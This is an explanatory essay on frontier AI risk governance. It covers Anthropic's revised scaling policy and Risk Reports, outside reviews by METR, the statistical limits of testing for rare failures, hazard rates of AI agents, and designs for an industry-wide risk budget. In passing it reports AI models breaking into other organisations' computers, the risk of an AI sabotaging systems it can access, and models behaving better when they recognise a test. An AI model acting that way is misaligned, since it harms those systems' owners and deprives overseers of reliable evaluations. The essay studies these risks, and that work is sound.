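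Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The May 2025 policy included an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was less careful. Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version considered here, 3.4, took effect in July.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Its policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

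This argument assumes that the other developers would become more dangerous if one stopped. Suppose five developers each carry an independent 2% risk of catastrophe per year, for a total of 9.6%. If one stops, the total falls to 7.8%. For the total to stay at 9.6%, the yearly risk from each of the other four would have to rise from 2% to about 2.5%. No one should take such a rise for granted, though it could happen if the developer that stopped had been doing safety research that the others used, or if its customers moved to less careful companies.

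The policy still contains some firm promises, which depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. In the remaining case, where at least one competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, although that is when the total risk could be highest.

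*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument over this between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among his reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied that the new policy gives Anthropic necessary flexibility, and that the company can do more to raise the industry's standards if it stays at the frontier. He cited costly decisions Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and blocking requests related to biological weapons.

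### Judging all the models together

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with every release. Each report covers all the company's publicly released models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has reported on before. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis.

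For each kind of danger, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Such an assessment reveals risk creep better than a test that compares each model with the last. In the example of ten releases, a report on the company's absolute risk would show 10% by the end, however small each step was. Anthropic has also promised to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

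If Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from the whole industry is high, it can still rely partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, but it must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it.

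These extra checks apply only if Anthropic itself judges that the industry's risk is high. The policy gives no figure for "high", doesn't require a cumulative probability for any stated period, and doesn't set a level of risk at which Anthropic must always stop. The company only has to explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks.

### From "very low" to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The main concern in this category is that an AI with access to important systems might sabotage them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic cited the recent incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computers.

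The risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons also rose, though not above "low", after Anthropic discovered a gap in its safeguards, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Some of the filters Anthropic relied on were therefore not running when it rated this danger for its previous Risk Report, published in February 2026.

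Ratings expressed in words are hard to add up. Suppose "low" means a 1% chance of catastrophe in each half-year between reports. A developer could then rate its risk "low" in ten consecutive reports while the total risk over those five years was 9.6%. If five developers had the same rating and their risks were independent, the total would be about 39%. If "low" meant 0.1% instead, the totals would be 1% and 4.9%. A government could reasonably respond very differently to those two sets of figures.

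The same difficulty affects the argument behind a rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in Anthropic's models, and that if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One reader might take these to mean a 1% chance of such misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards work, which leaves a 0.4% risk of catastrophe. Another might read them as 5% and 55%, which leaves a 2.25% risk, more than five times as much.

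Still, the change from "very low" to "low" showed that the absolute risk had risen. A report that compared the new models only with February's could have called the increase small without rating the absolute risk.

### The outside reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low.

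The other review covered whether AI could dramatically accelerate AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, such acceleration is a warning sign because every other danger could then develop very quickly. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. For example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one.

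The threshold also depends on a baseline. Suppose progress would have slowed from ten points a year to five, but help from AI keeps it at ten. Progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. In July, Anthropic revised the policy to make clear that this wouldn't count. To count, progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The company argues that if the overall pace is steady, there's a strong case that it will stay steady rather than accelerate.

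SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its models hadn't reached the threshold, though it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

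METR had much better access for this review, but readers can't check most of its reasoning. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, since helping competitors accelerate could raise the total risk, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. The policy requires a full external review when a report covers models that have crossed this threshold and its redactions would prevent an outside reader from judging the conclusions.

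### One training run at a time

OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, after one of its models came close to the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. It has also started making some decisions earlier, because a model can do harm before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about the risk a system poses.

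OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate precautions for research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. These reviews could catch a dangerous model before the public, or even most of the company's staff, can use it. But one model can also pass several reviews that each allow a little risk. If each of three stages carries a 0.1% risk, the model carries about 0.3% in total.

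A safety case could include that calculation, but somebody would first have to justify the 0.1%. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration for now. It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

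## Can testing show that a risk is small enough?

The simplest way to justify a figure such as 0.1% would be to test the system many times and count the failures. This works for common failures, but estimating the rate of a rare one may take more tests than anybody can run.

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The *rule of three* finds the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

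(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 1,000 clean tests rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. A system with a higher rate would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before testing. If one of the n tests fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

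If a risk budget allowed each AI release a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, confirming that releases met this limit would take about 60,000 trials without a catastrophe. Each trial is a whole release, from launch to retirement. At 100 releases a year, the trials would take 600 years, and the last models would have little in common with the first. For a failure that matters even at one in a billion uses, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to be independent, and a thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single test.

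### What aviation does instead

Engineers faced this problem when airliners began to depend on software. Showing by testing that a program meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't establish such reliability. They found that models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs also require far too much testing. Running several separately written versions of a program doesn't solve the problem either, because calculating their combined reliability means assuming that they fail independently.

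*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that engineers often cannot demonstrate that a system meets the most demanding requirements, even when they might be able to build one that does. A record without failures predicts surprisingly little. If we know nothing about a program's failure rate at the start and treat all rates as equally likely, then after 10,000 hours without a failure, the program has only a 50% chance of running another 10,000 hours without one.

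Testing can support more modest claims. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure are evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

Aviation regulators therefore set rules for how engineers write, review and test software, rather than asking for a measured failure rate. The rules are stricter where a failure would be worse. For the most critical programs, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Fail-safe design limits the damage if an error gets through.

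Aircraft makers use backups, careful procedures and line-by-line checks of software, but these don't remove the uncertainty. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which relied on computers for critical flight functions, although its head of avionics admitted that the agency couldn't fully verify the software. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft computers, suggests that the industry had moved too soon. It recommends designing a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. AI developers can copy the backups and procedures but not the line-by-line checks, because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from conditions that a programmer wrote.

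### From a thousand tests to a billion uses

If people use a model a billion times a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per use has a 63% chance of happening at least once on the first day. A developer who has run 1,000 tests without seeing the failure can't rule out that it would happen three million times a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap by measuring how near each test came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the hundredth attempt. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse two queries in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10 billion.

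Much of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts how the highest probability rises as people send more queries. It takes the ten highest probabilities in the test set and fits a straight line relating −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability, to the logarithm of the number of queries.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of success, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, and a developer could predict this before any test had produced a harmful answer.

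The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, because some misses were much larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

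Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a deployment, which can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer in more than half of attempts.

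The method can help a developer spot a danger that ordinary tests miss, but it can't show that a model is safe. The researchers checked forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries. But criminals adapt their requests to whatever works, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Somebody also has to think of the dangerous behaviour before they can measure how close the model came to it.

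### When one mistake ruins a long task

A chatbot's answers are mostly separate events, but an AI agent working on its own for hours can fail because of one early mistake. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

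Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute a task would take a human. The agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete a two-hour task 25% of the time and an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time. We'd expect this if a task consists of many steps that must all succeed and the agent rarely recovers from mistakes.

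The fit was good but not exact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the theory predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that rate for 15-minute tasks. Across the models, Ord's curve fitted about as well as METR's, although it had one adjustable number instead of two. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict, perhaps because they are better at correcting their mistakes.

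In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted a new analysis that let the hazard rise or fall during a task. The analysis used a Weibull curve, in which a number k equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is below 1 if it falls. The value of k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

Estimates of high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. If an agent completes half of all 100-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies that it completes 99% of tasks that take about 87 minutes. A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 reduces that length to about five minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long, so Ord concluded that these horizons are very uncertain.

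In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) then showed that such curves can't establish that the hazard within a task falls. The average hazard can fall even if the hazard within each task stays constant, because the attempts still running later on are mostly on easy tasks. Similarly, years without incident lower the estimated risk from a technology that may or may not be dangerous, even though the technology hasn't changed.

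Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent has a 50% success rate. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, two runs of a task will both succeed 50% of the time. If every run is a coin toss, both will succeed 25% of the time. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

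Zhao's analysis of repeated runs found no evidence that the hazard declines within tasks. For the five most capable models in METR's older dataset, it suggested that the hazard rises. The rise was less consistent in the newer dataset, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. The apparent rise could also mean that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately harder for AI. Testing that explanation would require running the same task at several lengths. Until someone does, a developer who has tested an agent only on one-hour tasks has little basis for predicting its failure rate over a month.

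### Estimating what nobody can test

Compounding errors also make attacks harder. A cyberattack that needs ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds about 35% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 95%, the attack succeeds about 60% of the time. Experts can estimate the probability of each step that leads to a catastrophe, even though nobody can run the catastrophe repeatedly to measure its frequency.

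In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two ways of estimating risk. One starts with specific scenarios and estimates how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. The other starts with a harm threshold and estimates the chance of crossing it, using a *Bayesian network*, a map of how each factor changes the probability of others.

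The research organisation SaferAI has tried the first approach on cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model,

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

If 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the expected harm would be about five times as high. Errors also multiply, so if each estimate could be off by a factor of three, the total could be off by a factor of 81.

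For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change as AI became more capable, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. The researchers also had an AI model play five experts. Its estimates of probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

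The human experts also disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so the estimates were least certain where the danger was greatest. In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 had already raised the estimated risk. In the other two, the estimated risk fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original data. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

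These are expected losses in dollars from fairly familiar crimes. Estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened are likely to be even less certain. Jackson and colleagues warn that modellers can cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their totals may be closer to a lower bound. Most models also treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Nobody can check the results against past catastrophes of this kind, whereas insurers can check flood estimates against past floods.

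One alternative is to ask experts for the total directly, as surveys about AI catastrophe do. Experts can then allow for reactions that a fixed chain of steps leaves out, such as criminals rushing to copy a profitable attack or companies improving their defences. But narrower questions are easier to answer, and the answers show where people disagree. It isn't clear which approach gives the better total, so it makes sense to try both and investigate any large difference.

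### A limit written as a probability

Tests can show that a system breaks a strict limit much more easily than they can show that it meets one. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 20,000 trials. Three failures in 1,000 independent trials would be overwhelming evidence that the system breaks the limit, because a system at the limit would fail three or more times in only about 1 in 50,000 such tests. No failures in 1,000 trials would be almost no evidence that the system meets it.

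A regulator would also have to say which estimate must meet the limit. Suppose experts think a release's risk is equally likely to be 1 in 200,000, 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. The middle estimate just meets a limit of 1 in 20,000, but the average is about 1 in 5,400, nearly four times the limit, and the highest is ten times the limit. A company that rates the risk "low" has to make the same choice, but the rating doesn't show which estimate it used.

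Tests can still provide part of the evidence that a risk is within a probability limit. Suppose there's a 1 in 20 chance that a capable group seriously tries to cause a catastrophe with a model, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model's safeguards fail to stop them. The risk is then 1 in 20,000. About 3,000 realistic, independent tests without a failure could support the figure for the safeguards, but the 1 in 20 would have to come from expert judgement. If the true chance of an attempt were 1 in 2, the release would carry ten times the permitted risk, even if the safeguards passed every test.

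## How could a budget for total AI risk be set and spent?

A regulator can set a risk limit for each release by dividing the total risk it will accept by the number of releases it expects. Suppose it will accept a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years, and expects five developers to make four releases a year each. That makes 200 releases, so the limit for each is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. A fixed limit of 0.1% per release would far exceed this budget, because 200 independent releases at that level carry a total risk of about 18%.

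### The catastrophe, the period and the ceiling

The regulator has to define a catastrophe before it can limit the probability of one. OpenAI has defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it's unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept. Under a definition that broad, a 1% budget would run out much sooner than under one that covers only the death of a tenth of humanity. The example here uses the narrower definition, which forecasters also use. The expert forecasts discussed earlier imply a risk of about 0.8% over the next ten years, and those from AI models imply about 2%, so it's uncertain whether a 1% ceiling would require developers to change anything.

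The length of the budget period matters because somebody will want a new budget when it ends. A new 1% budget every decade allows a total risk of about 9.6% over a century, and a new 1% budget every year allows the same total in ten years.

Where to set the ceiling is a value judgement. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in those industries, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider regulators the most legitimate people to make this choice. The level chosen can make a large difference. Under the AI Futures Project's example cap of 1% per company per month, one company could use up the whole ten-year budget in a month.

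### Why the shares can simply be added

If each of 200 releases has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk cannot exceed 1%, even if the releases share flaws. This follows from the union bound. Statisticians divide a permitted error rate among many tests in the same way, though *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that this is generally stricter than necessary.

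If the releases are independent, the true total risk is 0.995%, so the regulator has used almost all of its budget. If they all depend on one flaw that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of existing, the true total is also 1 in 20,000, and the regulator has used only a two-hundredth of its budget. In that case, it could have allowed each release a 1% risk. But it would need to be very sure that the releases would all fail together, since 200 independent releases at 1% each carry a total risk of about 87%.

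Medical researchers can avoid some of this waste. They usually accept a 5% chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. Each time they check the results partway through, they add another chance of that error, so they divide the 5% among the checks, a method called *alpha spending*. With five checks, equal shares under the union bound would be 1% each. But each check includes all the earlier patients, so the errors overlap, and statisticians can calculate by how much. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes one method that keeps the total at 5% while allowing about 1.6% at every check. Another keeps the same total but is very strict at the early checks and leaves about 4% for the last one.

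Nobody can calculate the overlap between AI releases that precisely, so the regulator would probably have to accept the waste.

### What a release has to pay for

Counting risk in units of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe keeps the sums in whole numbers. The budget is then 10,000 units, which allows 2,000 per developer and 50 per release.

Each model's 50 units have to cover its training and internal use as well as its time on sale. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from SaferAI, points out that an aircraft becomes dangerous when it starts flying, whereas people could lose control of an AI system while it is still in training. Suppose a model uses 10 units in training, 10 while only staff have access, and 2 a month for the 15 months it is on sale. If each of the five developers releases a new model every three months, each has five on sale at once. Together, those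 25 models use 600 units a year. Training and testing the 20 new models released each year uses another 400, which brings the total to 1,000 units, a tenth of the budget.

If the regulator counted only releases against the budget, a developer could train dangerous models and use them internally without using any of it. Suppose each developer also trains one model a year that it never releases, at the usual 20 units for training and internal use. Over ten years, those 50 models would use another 1,000 units.

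Keeping models on sale longer also uses more of the budget, even if no extra models are released. A model uses 50 units in total if it is sold for 15 months, and 92 if it is sold for three years. Counting each model's full time on sale, 200 models sold for three years would use 18,400 units, nearly twice the budget.

### When nobody knows how many releases are coming

Equal shares work only if the regulator knows the maximum number of releases. If developers make 300 releases instead of 200, and each release uses its full 50 units, the total risk could reach 1.5%.

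One solution is to give each release a smaller share than the one before, so that even an endless series of shares has a finite sum. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so release number k can have this fraction of the budget:

6 / (π²k²)

The first release gets about 61% of the budget, the second 15% and the third 7%. The shares never add up to more than the full budget, however many releases there are.

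They can also shrink more slowly. Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026), in *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, mention a series that falls in proportion to 1/k^1.6. With a 1% budget, the two series allow these risks:

| Release | Shares proportional to 1/k² | Shares proportional to 1/k^1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 164 | 1 in 229 |
| 2nd | 1 in 658 | 1 in 693 |
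| 12th | 1 in 23,700 | 1 in 12,200 |
| 101st | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 368,000 |
| 200th | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

This leaves very little of the budget for latecomers. Under the first series, the 20 releases in the first year get 97% of it. A new company whose first model is the 101st release gets about a ten-thousandth of the first release's share, even if its model is no more dangerous. Statisticians who test one idea after another have the same problem, and *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses "alpha-death" for the point after which almost no result can pass. Statisticians can often avoid this by limiting the proportion of their discoveries that are false, instead of the chance of even one false discovery. That doesn't help when even one catastrophe would be unacceptable.

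A regulator could make the competition fairer by applying the series to years instead of releases. With 20 releases a year, each release would be allowed a risk of 1 in 3,300 in the first year and 1 in 329,000 in the tenth. New and established companies would face the same limit in any year, but models released in the tenth year would still have to be a hundred times safer than those released in the first. That may be impossible if they are also more capable.

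Some medical trials face the same problem, because they add new treatments over time and nobody knows how many there will be. Yao and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use up any of the allowed error on treatments whose results are clearly good or clearly bad, which leaves more for later ones. But they can guarantee the limit on total error only if the results are independent, and treatments often share a comparison group, which makes their results related. A similar method for AI could therefore fail if releases shared a flaw.

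A safer way to reserve some of the budget for later releases is to pass on what earlier ones don't use. If evaluators estimate a model's risk at 20 units when it was allowed 50, the other 30 can go to later releases. The total stays within the ceiling as long as the estimate of 20 isn't too low. *Online multiple testing with super-uniformity reward* (2021) uses a similar method for statistical tests, called "delayed spending".

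### Keeping the account

Computer scientists already keep accounts like this to protect privacy. Each statistic released from a database can reveal a little about the people in it, even after someone adds random noise, and these small losses of privacy add up. A *privacy budget* limits the total. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) defines an odometer as a running bound that the true loss is unlikely ever to exceed. A filter is a rule for refusing any request whose answer would push the total over the budget.

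An AI regulator would need both, and it wouldn't have to fix all 200 shares in advance. *DDUO* (2021) notes that choosing the shares one at a time carries no penalty when privacy losses are simply added, although it does with more precise accounting. A regulator could therefore allow 100 units for an unusually valuable model and give later models less.

Privacy researchers have also learned that separate budgets can fail to limit a total. A planned web standard lets advertisers measure whether their ads lead to purchases, and each browser was to keep a separate privacy budget for each advertiser. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Big Bird* that one advertiser could learn more about a person than its own budget allowed, even without colluding with others. This is because what one advertiser learns affects which ads people see, which changes the data that others collect. A shared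 budget solves this, but somebody who controls many websites could use it up. The researchers therefore combined a shared budget with quotas tied to what users actually do, and the draft standard now uses their method.

One company's model could also help a rival build a more dangerous one. Unless the regulator includes that effect when it estimates the risk from either, five accounts of 2,000 units could allow more than 1% in total. A single shared account would give each developer a reason to release models quickly, before its rivals used up what was left. Quotas would prevent that, as long as a company couldn't get extra ones by splitting into subsidiaries.

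### Stopping when it is gone

Google uses *error budgets* to decide when engineers must stop changing its software. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an online game that should handle 99.9% of requests correctly. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail on 1,000 of them. If it fails on more, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target. Halting releases makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of outages. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

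Such a rule is easier to enforce when everyone agrees on the number before any dispute. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that product developers want to release features quickly while reliability engineers want fewer changes, and that an agreed measure can keep the outcome from depending on who negotiates better.

But Google can count failures after they happen, and its budget is renewable. As Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* explains, a frozen service can resume launches once it has regained some of its budget or a new month resets it. An AI regulator has to deduct the estimated chance of a catastrophe before one happens, and a month without a catastrophe doesn't restore the units already used. Google also aims to exceed its reliability target only slightly, since greater reliability would slow down new features, but an AI regulator has no similar reason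 to want developers to use the whole 1%.

The freeze also has to start before the budget runs out, because models already on sale keep using it. If 25 models together use 50 units a month and two years remain, the regulator must stop new releases while it still has 1,200 units left, or else withdraw some of the old models. It would also have to stop risky training runs, which use the budget too. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if programmers keep developing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and cause a series of broken releases afterwards. Similarly, if a freeze stopped AI releases but not training, the capability of the models on sale could jump suddenly when it ended.

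### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and keep the model, so the developer can't withdraw it after 15 months. Suppose an open model also uses 2 units a month and is released at the end of the second year. By the end of the tenth year, it will have used 192 units, compared with 30 for a model withdrawn after 15 months. The real figure could be higher, since people can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Because nobody can withdraw the model later, the regulator should count all of its risk against the budget at release.

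The end of the budget period creates a loophole. An open model released with one year left would use only 24 units before the period ended, so it would look cheaper than the closed model, even though people could go on using it for decades. The regulator can close the loophole by charging for the later years too. That needn't make the price infinite. If better defences reduce the model's monthly risk by 5% each month, its entire future uses 40 units:

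2 + 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.95² + … = 2 / 0.05 = 40

If the risk falls by only 1% a month, releasing the weights uses 200 units of the budget. The decision to allow open weights may therefore depend on a forecast of how quickly defences will improve.

It's also unclear whose share of the budget the risk should count against when another company modifies an open model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on where one organisation's responsibility ends when others adapt its model and build it into their own products. If the regulator counts the same risk against both companies, it wastes some of the budget, and if it counts the risk against neither, the total can exceed the ceiling.

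The five developers may not be the main source of risk. A comment on SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that even if every major company behaved responsibly, the open-source community could cause the same harms as a careless company a few years later. A regulator could set aside 2,000 units for everyone else, though this wouldn't by itself keep them within that limit. Each of the 200 releases would then get 40 units, or 1 in 25,000.

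### Credits and corrections

Some releases make other models less dangerous. For example, an AI system that finds and repairs security flaws could make it harder for criminals to misuse any model. Suppose it uses 50 units of the risk budget but lowers the risk from 25 other models by 0.2 units a month each for a year. That saves 60 units, so the release reduces total risk by 10 units.

If the regulator gives the developer credit for the 60 units and the real saving is only 30, the account shows total risk falling by 10 when it has risen by 20. Crediting a saving that doesn't exist can push total risk over the ceiling, which is worse than wasting part of the budget by ignoring a real one. It's therefore safer for the regulator to lower the other models' monthly charges only after evaluators find that those models have become less dangerous. Unfortunately, this gives the developer of the security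 tool little reward. Credit for withdrawing an old model is easier to justify, because the regulator can check that the model is gone.

A developer may also discover that an estimate was wrong after spending the units. Suppose a developer records 2 units a month for a model, then discovers after ten months that a safeguard was never switched on and the true figure was 20 a month. The developer should then correct the model's total from 20 units to 200. The extra 180 units would have covered more than three releases. A similar lapse happened at Anthropic, where some filters were off for nearly a year.

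If the regulator charged for underestimated risks only when they led to harm, developers could keep underestimating the risk until one ended badly. Google's example policy similarly accounts for failures missing from its records and failures counted by mistake.

Refunds need more caution, because a developer always benefits from finding that its models were safer than it thought. A year without incidents may justify lower future charges, but it doesn't justify refunding past ones. The regulator should also keep some units in reserve, since a correction could exceed the balance.

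### What people have proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon with its model's help. That is twice the share in our example, and 200 such decisions could add up to 2%. Their proposal is about individual decisions, not total risk. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities.

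Under SaferAI's framework, a company models how a catastrophe could happen, estimates the chance of each step, and works out what safeguards it needs at each level of capability to keep the risk within its limit. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skill needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of about $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the company can't reach that level of security, it must pause development.

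The framework calls the limit a "budget" that a developer can spend on different capabilities, for example by allowing more risk from hacking and less from biology. But the budget applies to one developer, so it doesn't limit the industry's total risk.

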